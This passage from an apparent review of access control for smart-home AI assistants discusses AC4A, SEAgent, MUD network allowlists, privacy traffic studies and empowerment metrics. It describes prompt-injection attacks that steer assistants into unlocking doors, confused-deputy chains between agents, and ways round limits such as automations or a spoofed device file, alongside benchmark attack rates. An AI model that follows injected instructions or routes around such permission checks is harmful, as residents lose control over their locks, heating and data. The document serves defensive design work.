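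If a resident tells the assistant to let the plumber in at three, its permission should cover unlocking the front door once, at about three o'clock, but not the back door or the entry codes. If the resident then adds that the plumber needs hot water, the assistant also needs some access to the boiler. Restarting it with new permissions and an empty memory would be safe, but it would forget the plumber. If it keeps its memory, anything misleading it has read stays there while its permissions grow.

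Christodorescu and colleagues recommend putting firm limits outside the model, in ordinary software that gives the same answer every time. They argue that a language model trained never to open the door to strangers would follow that rule only with some probability. Even if it refused improper requests 99% of the time, an attacker could keep trying until one got through. Two designs from 2026 put limits outside the model in different ways.

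### Permissions for each part of the house

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a permission system for software agents. The system treats the agent as untrusted and blocks any protected action the user hasn't permitted. It arranges whatever needs protecting in a hierarchy, like folders on a computer. A calendar, for example, divides into years, months and days, and permission for a month covers every day in it. Each permission pairs a place in the hierarchy with an action, such as reading or creating.

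When the agent makes a request, the system intercepts it and works out which permissions the request needs. It then subtracts the permissions the user has granted and refuses the request if anything is left over. A request to read events in January and February fails if the user has granted access only to January, because February remains. The system repeats the calculation for each action, so permission to read never counts towards permission to create.

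The scheme would fit a smart home easily, though Sharma and Grossman don't discuss one. The hierarchy could run from the house to the front door to the bolt, with locking and unlocking as separate actions. The assistant could then have permission to lock every door in the house but not to unlock any. This solves the problem of the SmartThings bundles if whoever defines the actions keeps the risky ones separate.

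In one demonstration, an agent used a calendar, a travel website and a payment wallet to book a flight. When it had permission only to read June's calendar, it could not read July's or add an event in June. It could search for flights but could not book one until the user approved that booking, and the system then stopped it from reading the credit card. The same permissions worked when the agent used the websites through a browser, where the system covered the forbidden parts of the page. These demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but Sharma and Grossman report no success rates and do not measure how often the system would get in a user's way.

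The design has several weaknesses that would matter in a house. Somebody has to write the function that links each command to the permissions it needs, and the system cannot check that function. If the lock's maker classifies the command "open for delivery" as reading the lock's status, the system will let anyone with read permission use it. Sharma and Grossman regard writing and maintaining these links as the biggest practical limitation.

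The permissions also can't yet express conditions on amounts. Sharma and Grossman give the example of a purchase of less than 200 dollars. Similarly, a household couldn't let the assistant heat the house to 21 degrees but no higher. Permissions last until somebody removes them, so the one granted for the plumber would still apply next week. Permission for one level of the hierarchy also covers anything a developer later adds beneath it. If an update gave the lock a new way of opening and filed it under an action the assistant was already allowed to take, the assistant could use it without anyone's approval.

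The system can enforce only the permissions it receives. It offers several ways to create them. In the loosest, which Sharma and Grossman call YOLO, a language model grants whatever permissions the agent turns out to need. They say this mode provides no security beyond a log.

### Tracking where a request came from

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different risk, that someone else's words may steer the assistant. A web page or message can contain text that a language model mistakes for an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. The paper's system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which fixed rules apply to every program and no program can exempt itself.

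SEAgent labels each tool an assistant can use. The labels record whether the tool acts on something local, external or physical; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the action is; and whether its results are private or can be trusted. While the assistant works on a request, SEAgent builds a graph of where information has flowed and checks it against a set of rules before each tool use. One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive action that changes something if unchecked information from outside came earlier in the flow.

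In one example from Ji and colleagues, an untrusted web-browsing agent sends a message to a second agent that controls a smart lock, and the second agent tries to open the door. The lock agent is authorized to use the lock, but SEAgent blocks it because the attempt began with a message from an agent that nobody had vetted. This directly addresses the confused deputy problem, though Ji and colleagues show it only as a worked example and had no large benchmark for attacks between agents.

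SEAgent was tested against prompt injection on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.82% of the time against an older defence that isolates tools from each other, and never against SEAgent. On the second benchmark, attacks meant to cause physical harm succeeded against the unprotected agent in 21.76% of cases when they arrived through a tool's output, and in 80% when they came from a database the agent consulted. SEAgent stopped all of these attacks.

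The zeros apply to the attacks in those benchmarks and to tools with correct labels. A language model proposed the labels and people checked them, which is feasible for 80 tools but harder for a household that buys a new device every few months.

How much SEAgent reduced the agent's usefulness depended on the task. In a test without its memory component, it wrongly blocked no tasks that used one or two tools and 5.13% of those that used three or more. With the memory component on, it chose the right tools and settings 68.29% of the time on average, compared with 72.97% for the unprotected agent. But in tasks with two tools, such as locking the door and turning down the heating, it scored only 50%, compared with 74.39% for the unprotected agent. The memory component also raised the average time for a one-tool task from 1.83 to 5.79 seconds, a long delay for switching on a lamp. Checking the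 rules took less than a hundredth of a second in another test, so it was not the cause.

Both wrongly blocked tasks involved looking something up on Wikipedia and then recording health data or booking an appointment. A home assistant would be wrongly blocked in the same way if it checked the weather forecast online and then tried to turn up the boiler. The resident could fix this by labelling the forecast as trusted, but then anyone who tampered with the forecast could influence the boiler.

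SEAgent allows any action that no rule forbids, which is the more serious gap for a household. Ji and colleagues assume that an agent exceeds its task only when an outsider prompts it to. If a resident asks whether the door is locked and the assistant misunderstands and tries to open it, no outside information is involved, so the standard rules don't apply and the door opens. AC4A would block this unless the resident had already given permission to unlock the door. None of SEAgent's four standard rules uses the label for physical actions either, although a household could add one that always asks before opening a door.

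SEAgent would also fail to stop the lamp from opening the door if the person labelling the tools considered only the lamp. They would label it low-sensitivity, and a web page could then get it switched on. The household's own rule, which isn't in SEAgent's graph, would open the door. A tool's sensitivity depends on what the house has connected to it, but SEAgent's labels don't change while the system runs.

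The two designs could work together. AC4A's suits the few actions that a household wants to forbid by default, and SEAgent's suits the many that are normally harmless but shouldn't be triggered by something the assistant read.

### Giving an agent the run of the house

Some researchers find the existing limits too tight. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, built agents for Home Assistant, a popular open-source program for running a smart home. Home Assistant's interface for language models lets a model make only a limited set of requests, and only about devices that the household has exposed to it. Through this interface, the model can't do administrative work, such as repairing a broken automation.

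Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez did not use this interface because they found it too narrow and wanted the agents to have more autonomy. Instead, they connected their agents to the general programming interface, which manages devices, automations and links to other services. In this report's terms, that change mainly gave the agents more permissions, and their autonomy came from being allowed to use those permissions without asking.

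The researchers still restricted the agents to tools written for them, with no access to the operating system or the network settings. Access depended on a temporary token that a user could cancel. The test home mixed real devices, such as a light, with dummy ones, and included nothing critical. When the researchers asked an agent for information from a forbidden part of the system, it tried to get it with the tools it had and failed. A limit outside the model should block access in this way even when the agent is willing to try.

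The competence test used the hardest category of HomeBench, a collection of 175,000 smart-home requests. Each request in that category covers several devices and mixes instructions that the home can carry out with others that it can't. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's commands that were correct with the share of the correct commands that it gave. ReAct and Reflexion are methods that let a model act in steps and look at the results. Reflexion also has the model write notes on what went wrong.

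| Model | One attempt | ReAct | Reflexion | One attempt, improved prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 86.3 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 89.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.7 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.2 | 85.3 | 84.7 | 86.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.0 | 77.7 | 76.6 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.4 | 45.4 | 44.6 | 52.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.3 | 27.7 | 28.8 | 37.7 |

Working in steps made five of the six models worse, in some cases only slightly. A better prompt, which gives the model no extra power over the house, helped all but one. Each score comes from 250 requests and has a margin of error of up to 6.2 points, so most of the differences within a row are too small to mean much. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez chose the models partly for their price, and stronger ones might do better.

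They also wrote 50 scenarios about things going wrong, such as power cuts, failed updates and conflicting sensor readings, and tested the models on 25 of them. They concluded that the step-by-step agents did better as a group on these scenarios, but the scores, which range from 33.2 to 48.6, don't support this. Grok with ReAct scored highest at 48.6, with a margin of 10 points either way, and the same model scored 47.0 in a single attempt. The results do suggest that none of these models is ready to handle a household emergency alone.

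The experiments didn't compare the wide interface with the narrow one, so they don't show that the extra permissions were useful. An F1 score also weights all mistakes equally, so it doesn't show whether a model that scores 90 makes its errors on lamps or on locks, which the household needs to know.

Among their other successes, the agents wrote working automations. An agent that is barred from controlling the lock but allowed to write automations could write one that unlocks the door when the lamp comes on, unless the platform checks each new automation against the permissions of whoever wrote it. A household should therefore treat permission to create automations as one of the most powerful it can grant, equal to permission to unlock the door.

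### Limits that software can't lift

All of these limits are software, so a faulty update or an intruder can change them. As one example of a dependable limit, Christodorescu and colleagues cite a computer processor's ability to block anything stored in memory marked as data from running. They ask what a defence built on this limit would be worth if it worked only some of the time. Household devices can also have physical limits that their software cannot override.

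A thermal cut-out on a boiler is a switch that opens when the water gets too hot. If it is wired into the burner's own circuit, it shuts the burner off whether the order to heat came from a resident, the assistant or an intruder. A maximum temperature stored in the thermostat's settings looks similar in the app but offers much less protection, because anyone who can change the settings can remove it. A buyer can tell the two apart by asking whether an update could raise the limit, since an update can change a stored setting but not a switch wired into the circuit.

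Physical limits also reduce how often a device needs to ask before acting. Each wrong opening of the lock did 500 units of harm, so the lock had to be right more than 99.96% of the time before it could act alone. If hardware keeps the harm of a mistake below 10 units, and asking still counts as 0.2 units, being right 98% of the time is enough. When a harmful command reaches the device despite permissions that make this less likely, physical limits reduce the harm it does.

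They need careful design, because a limit on one quantity may leave another free. Suppose the front door also had a motor to swing it, with a clutch that slips at a torque of 8 newton-metres. Force is torque divided by the distance from the hinge:

F = τ / r.

At the outer edge, 0.8 metres from the hinge, the door pushes with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. Five centimetres from the hinge, the same torque produces 160 newtons, enough to hurt a child's fingers. The clutch doesn't limit speed either. The door's energy grows with the square of its speed, so if it swings twice as fast, it hits with four times the energy before the clutch has any effect. A safe door would need a limit on speed as well as torque, and a guard over the hinge.

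A physical limit also can't take account of who is asking or why. The cut-out prevents the boiler from overheating but allows the assistant to heat an empty house to 28 degrees for a fortnight. The clutch works the same way for a resident and a burglar. Such limits suit harms that depend on heat, force or speed, but the harm in opening a door depends on who is outside, which no clutch or fuse can detect.

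Hardware can still help with the lock by separating locking from unlocking. The motor could be built to push the bolt shut but not draw it back, so people would open the door with a key from outside or a handle from inside. The app that locks the door at night would work as before. A battery monitor with too many permissions, an assistant that makes a mistake or a rule about the hall lamp could at worst lock the door at the wrong moment. However, residents could no longer let in a courier while they are at work, and some would want to keep that feature. They would then rely on software to keep the door locked, and should give as few programs as possible permission to open it.

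## What a device may know and whom it may contact

Limits on actions do little to restrict the porch camera, because it hardly acts on anything. It matters to the household because of what it records and who gets the recordings. This is also partly true of devices that do act. A thermostat allowed only to run the boiler can still record when everybody leaves for work.

### Collecting, inferring and sending

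A device collects data when a sensor takes a reading or when the device logs what somebody did with it. It infers when its software draws a conclusion from data, such as that a resident has gone to bed. It sends when it passes readings or conclusions to another machine. These steps can happen at different times and places. A plain thermostat collects a temperature, uses it and discards it, while a manufacturer's server can draw new conclusions from readings years after a device sent them for another purpose.

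*Information Exposure From Consumer IoT Devices* (Ren, Dubois and colleagues, 2019) sorts the information that devices can expose into three categories. Stored data includes the personal details people enter during set-up. Sensor data includes pictures, sound and movement. Activity data, which is easy to overlook, records how people use a device. Even if a lamp has no camera or microphone, a list of the times when somebody switched it on shows roughly when the residents get up and go to bed.

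Many people would probably let their devices collect data if they could stop the devices from sending it. *User Empowerment in the Internet of Things* (2011), a concept paper, tells the story of a woman who starts a phone app called "keep me offline" on her way home from a party. Her friends can no longer see where she is, and her kitchen won't report that she had a glass of milk before bed, but the house will still be warm when she arrives.

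Removing a sensor stops it from collecting data, and blocking a device's network connection stops the device from sending data. Limiting what is inferred from the data is harder, because inference happens in software, often on someone else's computer, and leaves no trace that a resident could notice.

### How readings combine

Suppose the house is empty for one in four daytime hours, and the assistant can see the household's electricity use, a motion sensor in the thermostat, and the lock's record of when the door opened. None of these seems very private, but each can give a reading that is somewhat more common when nobody is home. The strength of each clue is the ratio of how often that reading occurs when the house is empty to how often it occurs when someone is home. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 3 by each ratio gives the odds that the house is empty.

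| Reading | Share of empty hours | Share of occupied hours | Ratio | Chance the house is empty, given this and the rows above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use is low | 90% | 30% | 3 | 50% |
| The motion sensor detects nothing | 100% | 20% | 5 | 83% |
| The door opened and closed just before the quiet began | 80% | 20% | 4 | 95% |

The figures are invented, and 95% is somewhat too high because the calculation treats the clues as independent. A resident taking a nap, for example, uses little electricity and also doesn't move. A few weeks of such records would also show which hours the house is usually empty, which is more useful to a burglar than knowing about one afternoon.

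Removing one reading doesn't help much. The estimate is still 80% without the motion sensor, 83% without the lock and 87% without the electricity data. It matters more whether any one party receives all three. In this house the assistant does, and knowing who is home also lets it time its commands better. Outside the house, that party could be a cloud company that works for several makers. Ren and colleagues warn that such companies may gain a detailed view of what happens in a home.

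Encryption leaves traffic patterns visible, as Loke noted, so an outsider may not need the readings. Ren and colleagues found that someone watching only the network traffic, encrypted or not, could reliably infer what was happening with 30 of the 81 devices tested. *BehavIoT*, a 2023 Northeastern University study, modelled the vast majority of smart-home devices' behaviour from network traffic alone.

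### What devices send, and to whom

For their 2019 study, Ren and colleagues bought 46 devices in the United States and 35 in Britain. They bought 26 models in both countries, so the 81 devices included 55 different products. The team ran 34,586 controlled experiments, such as switching a device on, moving in front of a camera or giving a voice command. They also let 36 people use the American devices for six months in a laboratory furnished as a studio flat.

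Of the 81 devices, 72 contacted at least one company other than the maker. These companies included "support parties", which rent out computing or storage, and "third parties", such as advertising and analytics firms. Among the American devices, 56% contacted at least one destination outside their own region, as did 83.8% of the British ones. Every device sent some data unencrypted. One video doorbell sent recordings to its service provider whenever it detected movement, without notifying the people it filmed or getting their consent.

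These results are from 2019, and they show more about who received data than what the data was. The researchers didn't decrypt encrypted connections, partly because trying to often made the devices malfunction. Knowing that a device contacted a rented server in another country doesn't establish whether that server holds only software updates or video of the porch.

In *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 77 devices from 38 brands popular in China. They recorded 108 hours of traffic between March 2024 and June 2025, covering set-up, use, idle periods and removal from the app. The table gives the average number of servers each type of device contacted.

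| Device type (number tested) | Maker's servers | Support parties | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights (6) | 1.83 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Plugs (12) | 1.75 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Hubs (9) | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Doorbells (3) | 4.33 | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| Cameras (29) | 4.03 | 5.03 | 4.00 |
| Speakers (9) | 23.44 | 3.00 | 2.33 |

The lights and plugs had few contacts, none of them third parties, while the cameras and speakers had many more. Four other devices, including a television and a robot cleaner, contacted more than 35 of their makers' servers on average. "Third party" has a narrower meaning here than in the 2019 study. Jin and colleagues counted a company as a support party if the maker's privacy documents identified it as one, so the last column partly measures what those documents left out. Several cameras and a speaker contacted the website of Baidu, a search company, for no apparent reason.

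About 99.75% of the traffic stayed in China, although 32 of the 77 devices sent some data abroad. Much of the foreign traffic was for basic services such as checking the time or looking up internet addresses. Percentages of traffic are a poor guide to privacy, because a camera's video uses far more data than a message saying that nobody is home. Companies that serve many devices are a bigger concern because, as Jin and colleagues note, they could work out which devices a household owns. Alibaba's cloud service and Xiaomi each received traffic from 20 of the devices, and Tencent from 12.

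Encryption was better than in the earlier American and British results. However, 40 devices were tested on whether they properly check the certificate that proves a server's identity, and 23 did not. Such a device could send its encrypted data to an impostor. Ten devices received updates during the study, and afterwards they contacted nearly the same destinations as before.

The recordings average less than an hour and a half per device. That is long enough to find the servers a lamp uses every day, but too short to find one it contacts once a month or only when something breaks.

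### What local processing prevents

With local processing, the device or another machine in the house, rather than a remote server, analyses the data. A porch camera could recognise that someone is at the door and send only that message to the owner's phone. The maker would never receive the video, so it couldn't reuse it, sell it or lose it in a data breach. The camera could also keep recognising visitors during an internet outage. Pérez Hernández and Reiff-Marganiec wanted objects to keep control of their data for similar reasons.

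Local processing doesn't reduce what the camera collects, so the courier's face is still in the recording. It also doesn't prevent inference, which now happens inside the house. The conclusion may be more sensitive than the data behind it. The words "nobody home" are more useful to a burglar than a month of temperature readings, so a maker's promise that raw data never leaves the house gives little protection if the conclusions do. The timing of messages also reveals information. If the camera sends one only when somebody comes to the door, an observer can count the visitors.

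Keeping data at home can also shift power between the people who live there. The owner, who has the login, may be able to see when another resident came in last night, and that resident may mind this more than the manufacturer having the same record.

A device that processes its data locally may still need outside contacts to receive commands. *Network Traffic Characteristics of IoT Devices in Smart Homes* (2021), which monitored a home network with ten smart devices, found that two plugs and a bulb took commands directly from a phone on the same network, but through a remote server when the phone was elsewhere. A resident who wants to turn up the boiler from the train therefore needs it to stay connected to something outside the house, while a lamp can probably do without an outside connection.

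A household can check part of a maker's claim by cutting off the camera's internet access and seeing whether it still recognises people. If it does, the recognition happens locally. The camera could still send data once it is back online, so the household needs a lasting limit on its contacts to prevent that.

### From the maker's file to the router's rules

A router can limit a device's contacts without the device's cooperation, but somebody has to list the contacts that it needs. Lear, Droms and Romascanu (2019), in *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification*, set out a standard way for makers to provide this list. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued it as RFC 8520. Engineers call it MUD for short. The process normally works as follows:

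1. The device joins the network and announces a web address, which leads to a file about that type of device.
2. The router or switch passes the address to a program called the MUD manager. In a home, this can run on the router itself.
3. The manager downloads the file and its digital signature, and checks that the signature is valid.
4. The manager may ask whoever administers the network to approve the device. It can skip this step for a familiar device or type.
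5. The manager translates general terms in the file, such as "devices from the same manufacturer", into the addresses of actual devices in the house.
6. The manager configures the nearest switch or router to enforce the rules.
7. When the device leaves the network, the manager removes them.

The standard's own example is a light bulb. Lear and colleagues explain that a bulb doesn't need to read the news or talk to the refrigerator, and that it "has no social networking friends". In plain words, the rules for this bulb are:

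- The bulb may open a connection to one named server, on the port normally used for secure web traffic.
- That server may reply over a connection that the bulb has opened, but may not open one itself.
- The bulb may use the local network's services for looking up internet names and telling the time. Every device gets this permission unless its file removes it.
- Nothing else may pass to or from the bulb.

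Even this short example contains an error, because the file gives the server's name as test.example.com and the explanation below it gives a different name. The file also covers only IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, so on a network that used only the older system, the router would block the bulb from reaching its own server.

More importantly for the household, the rules don't let a phone in the living room send a command straight to the bulb, as the 2021 study observed with a real bulb. Every command has to go through the maker's server, which can log it. A maker could easily add a rule allowing local traffic, but the example shows how a list of permitted contacts can tie a device more closely to its maker.

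The rules also control whom a device contacts, but not what it sends. If the camera may contact its maker's server, the router will let through one picture of a courier or a whole day of video, and encryption prevents it from distinguishing the two. A router filters only traffic that passes through it. If the drone in Loke's example reached the light bulbs directly by radio, a MUD file would not have stopped it.

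### Which threats the file addresses

Lear and colleagues write that MUD "primarily addresses threats to the device rather than the device as a threat". The bulb's rules keep strangers on the internet from reaching it. If an intruder takes it over, the rules make it hard to use the bulb against other targets. But the rules offer little protection against a device that works as its maker intended. A camera maker that shares data with an advertising company can list that company's server in the file, and the router will treat it as a legitimate contact.

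The household doesn't have to accept the list. Lear and colleagues call the files suggestions, and the local network administrator may ignore any part of them. An owner could remove the advertising server and keep the rest. This is one of the standard's best features, but it assumes that a home has somebody who can make such changes. *SoK* (2020), a survey of MUD deployments, proposes letting users set their own policies alongside the maker's file. That would help an owner who knows what to block, though few would recognise an advertising server by its name.

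A compromised device could also misidentify itself. Devices usually announce the file's address when they request a network address (through a protocol called DHCP), and this method requires no proof that a device is what it claims to be. *FIDEM* (Lotto, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2026) describes how a compromised lamp could exploit this by announcing the address of the file for a camera from the same maker. The manager would accept the file because its signature is genuine, and would then let the lamp contact everything the camera may contact.

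The standard includes a safer method that uses a certificate in the device, but Lotto and colleagues know of no openly available implementation that supports it. In their alternative, the device proves, without revealing its secret key, that it is entitled to the file it names. This added about 5 milliseconds to the time two small commercial boards took to join the network. Lear and colleagues foresaw the problem and advised managers not to give a device extra access based on an unproven claim. A household that followed this advice would use the rules only to reduce the contacts a device is allowed. Neither measure would help against a genuine device whose file allows too much.

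### Does a smart object have one purpose?

MUD is based on the premise that a smart object has a specific purpose, so all other uses are by definition unintended, and that an object with few uses has few communication patterns, which its maker can list.

The first step depends on whose intentions count. A maker may intend its bulb to work only with the maker's app, while the owner bought the bulb to use with the assistant. A router following the maker's file would treat the owner's use as unintended and block it. A security standard could then enforce a business decision, though the owner could override it.

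The second step is a factual claim that holds for some devices much better than others. The lights in Jin and colleagues' study contacted about two servers each. *Clear as MUD* (2018) presented a tool that generates a MUD file from a recording of a device's traffic, and applied it to 28 consumer devices. But *Defining the Behavior of IoT Devices Through the MUD Standard* (Hernández-Ramos, Matheu and colleagues, 2021) reviews later work that used the tool on smart televisions, cameras and a doorbell and found limits in what the standard could express.

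Devices also have contacts that they rarely use. *The Forest Behind the Tree* (2025) reports an experiment that blocked the traffic already seen from ten smart-home devices to find out what they would try next. The experiment identified 254 distinct traffic flows, about 25 per device, and more than 27% of them appeared only because of the blocking. A list of allowed contacts based on normal use would leave out these flows, so the router would block a device's back-up server just when the main one had failed. This would be a nuisance for a lamp, but a boiler might miss an urgent software fix.

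Recording a device's traffic for longer helps only a little. *From Source Code to Network Profile* (Lotto, Almenhali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool from 2018 needs four to six months of traffic and can still miss contacts that occur only after a fault or under unusual settings. If an intruder already controls the device during the recording, the list will include the intruder's server. *Can Allowlists Capture the Variability of Home IoT Device Network Behavior?* (He, Bryson and colleagues) adds that earlier studies typically took place in controlled laboratories, whereas people at home may use their devices quite differently.

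*From Source Code to Network Profile* offers makers an alternative, a tool called AutoMUD. It uses a language model to help search a device's source code for every connection the software could make, and links each rule in the resulting file to the code that justifies it. In a test on three common networking programs, it produced the expected file. These were general-purpose Linux programs, so the test doesn't show how well the tool would work on the full software of a commercial camera.

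Reading the source code solves the problem of rare contacts, but the code shows what a device can do, while a MUD file is meant to list what it is allowed to do. AutoMUD leaves out connections that are disabled or unreachable, but if a developer left a working connection to a test server in the product, the tool could create a rule allowing it. Somebody still has to decide which abilities the device needs, and the tool's links between rules and code would make this easier.

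### A file for a robot or an assistant

Lear and colleagues exclude general-purpose computers because no maker can foresee whom they will need to contact. They also exclude devices that have few uses but communicate very broadly. Household robots and assistants are hard cases for both exclusions.

Suppose a household buys a robot that cleans, tidies and fetches things. Its maker could write a file with hardly more rules than the bulb's. The robot could contact the maker's server for updates, accept commands from phones on the home network, look up names and check the time. The file would forbid all other traffic. It would be short only because the robot has few contacts, even though it has many uses, so the second step of the argument can hold where the first fails. The file would protect the robot against strangers who wanted to steer it, but it would not limit which rooms the robot may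 enter, what it may film there or what it may pick up.

The kitchen assistant is harder to restrict. One possible file would let it contact only the company that runs its language model and the other devices in the house. The router could enforce this easily. When a resident asked about train times, the company's computers would look them up and send back the answer. But this short list would limit very little, because every conversation, calendar entry and camera picture could leave the house over the connection to the company, and misleading instructions from any web page could come in the same way.

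A second possible file would let the assistant contact any website directly, which barely limits it. A third would allow only a weather service, a grocer and a calendar, so the assistant would fail at the first unusual request. The underlying difficulty is that the assistant's needs change with each task, as Christodorescu and colleagues noted about least privilege. MUD files can't keep up with these changes. By default, a manager waits 48 hours after fetching a file before checking for a new version, by which time the plumber's visit will be over.

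Writing the limit into the files of the devices that the assistant commands would work better. The standard lets a file restrict a device to approved controllers, and the household decides which machines to approve. The lock's file could allow local commands only from an approved controller, and the residents could choose not to approve the assistant. The router would then drop any command that the assistant sent directly to the lock, whatever the assistant had been told or tricked into doing. The lamp could still accept the assistant's commands.

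This leaves one large gap if the lock also stays in contact with its maker's server. The company behind the assistant might send the command to that server, which would pass it to the lock over a connection that the router allows. To prevent this, the household would have to refuse to link the assistant's account to the lock's, or block the lock's outside contact and give up remote opening. That may be reasonable for the lock, since it is the device on which a wrong command does the most harm.

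### Few makers publish a file

The MUD standard has been studied far more than it has been used. The cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built four trial versions for homes and small businesses, described in NIST's *Securing Small-Business and Home Internet of Things Devices*. In 2021, Hernández-Ramos and colleagues found that MUD was not yet widely deployed. In March 2025, *Operational Considerations for Use of DNS in Internet of Things (IoT) Devices* (Richardson and Pan, 2025) still described network operators as beginning to deploy it, and gave advice on the practical difficulty of using server names in MUD files. Both 2026 papers by Lotto and colleagues describe adoption as limited.

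*Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a system for automatically cutting off misbehaving devices. It doesn't rely on MUD, partly because a 2020 survey found that most commercial makers published no MUD files. Most of these assessments come from researchers who are proposing an alternative or an improvement, so they have some reason to stress the problem. But their assessments agree over six years, and Richardson and Pan, who wrote guidance for people using the standard, don't contradict them.

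Few makers publish a file listing a device's contacts, partly because of the work involved. In a large company, the teams that write the device's software, run its servers and manage its networks may each know only some of the contacts, and somebody has to update the file for each version. The benefit goes mostly to the customer. Lear and colleagues acknowledged in the standard itself that developers would have no reason to give the network any information unless it would otherwise refuse the device access. But almost no devices have a file, so routers can hardly refuse those without one, since owners would return the router. Makers therefore have little to lose by not publishing files.

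A household that wants such limits today will mostly have to set them itself, and the work varies greatly by device. It can block the lamp's internet access if the lamp takes commands over the home network. It can allow the boiler to contact a few servers and check after a fault or an update whether it needs another. A list of allowed servers for the camera would be long and uncertain, so choosing a camera that stores its video at home would probably achieve more. Such a list would limit the assistant very little, so it is more useful to decide which devices accept its commands and which readings it receives.

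## Measuring how much power a device has

A household that changes what a device may do will sometimes want to know whether the device has become more or less powerful, for example when the assistant gains control of the lamp but loses control of the lock. Information theorists have proposed a single number for a device's power, which would make such changes easy to compare.

### Empowerment in bits

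*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced a measure called empowerment to give artificial agents a sensible goal when they had no assigned task. Its advice to such an agent was to "keep your options open". A household could use the same measure for the opposite purpose, to limit a device's power.

Klyubin and colleagues treat the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by acting and later reads the result with its own sensors. If different actions reliably lead to different readings, the message gets through and the agent has control. Even an agent with a hundred actions therefore has no control if they all lead to the same reading.

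The amount that gets through is the mutual information between the action A and the later reading S:

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) × p(s|a) × log₂ [p(s|a) ÷ p(s)].

The sum covers every pair of an action a and a reading s. p(a) is how often the agent takes the action, p(s|a) is the chance of the reading after that action, and p(s) is the chance of the reading overall. The logarithm is zero when the action makes no difference to the reading, and it grows as the action makes the reading more likely than usual. The logarithm has base 2, so the sum is in bits. One bit is a free choice between two outcomes, and each further bit doubles the number of outcomes.

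Mutual information depends on the agent's habits, since an agent that always does the same thing sends no message. Empowerment removes this dependence by using whichever mix of actions gives the highest value:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

Engineers call this maximum the channel's capacity. For control over several steps, A stands for a sequence of actions and S for the reading after the last one. The result describes what the agent could do, even if it never does it.

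When each action has only one possible outcome, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. The switch in the table needs the full formula.

| Device | Calculation | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp with 256 brightness levels | log₂ 256 | 8 bits |
| Gas valve, open or shut | log₂ 2 | 1 bit |
| Thermostat that can move up one, down one or stay put, over three steps | log₂ 7 | about 2.8 bits |
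| Switch that ends up in the wrong position 10% of the time | 1 − 0.47 | about 0.53 bits |

The thermostat has 27 possible sequences of moves, but they lead to only seven final settings, from three below the start to three above it. If the switch gets equal numbers of "on" and "off" commands, its position has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the command reduces that to 0.47 bits, so the command provides 0.53 bits of information about the position.

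These figures depend on details that are easy to overlook. If a failed command leaves the switch where it was, and the light is off, only the "on" command can fail and the figure rises to 0.76 bits. The thermostat's score depends on the time allowed. With half-degree steps between 5 and 30 degrees, 25 moves from the middle would be enough to reach any of the 51 settings, which gives 5.7 bits. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) also distinguishes an agent's empowerment in its current state from its average over all states. A lock with a flat battery has zero empowerment in its current state, but its average may be close to one bit.

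### Why the lamp outscores the gas valve

The lamp in the table has eight times the score of the gas valve, although the worst it can do is annoy somebody. Suppose the assistant controls both the lamp and the front-door lock, for a total of 9 bits. Taking away the lock would reduce its score to 8 bits, while taking away the lamp would reduce it to 1. A household that wanted to lower the score as much as possible by taking away one device would therefore take the lamp and let the assistant keep the lock.

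Klyubin and colleagues considered it an advantage that the measure ignores the "meaning" of actions and states, because this lets them compare agents with entirely different bodies and surroundings. But the meaning of an action is most of what matters to someone setting limits.

A household could group outcomes that it regards as equivalent. If it cares only whether the hall is lit or dark, the lamp's 256 levels become two and its score falls to 1 bit. The lamp then has the same score as the gas valve, which is still wrong. To rank the valve higher, the household would have to weight each outcome by the harm it could do, and those weights would largely determine the score. It might as well use the harm figures directly, as Horvitz's rule does when a device decides whether to ask.

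### Effects that a device can't sense

Klyubin and colleagues' definition of empowerment counts only the effects that an agent can detect with its own sensors. In one of their experiments, an agent on an unlimited grid could move one square at a time in four directions or stay still. It could reach 61 squares in five steps, so its empowerment was log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. The researchers then added a box that the agent could push. If the agent could sense the box's position, its empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits close to the box, because it could now also choose where the box ended up. If it couldn't sense the box, its empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere, even though it could still push the box.

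A gas valve would likewise score 1 bit with a sensor that reports whether gas is flowing and zero without one, though the same amount of gas could escape into the kitchen either way. Removing the sensor may make the valve more dangerous, because it could no longer detect that it had failed to close. If a regulator set a maximum score for household devices, a manufacturer could comply by removing sensors.

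The obvious correction is to measure the effects with the household's instruments, such as the gas meter, instead of the device's. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the formula that allows this, because whoever applies it chooses which parts of the future state count. But somebody has to list every effect worth measuring, and anything missing from the list still counts as zero. For example, if the porch camera sends a month of recordings to an advertiser, no instrument in the house will show a difference.

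### What sensing adds to control

Sensors also help a device before it acts. Suppose the house has a garage door opener with a single button that opens the door if it is closed and closes it if it is open. The assistant may press the button but doesn't know whether the door is open or closed, and both are equally likely.

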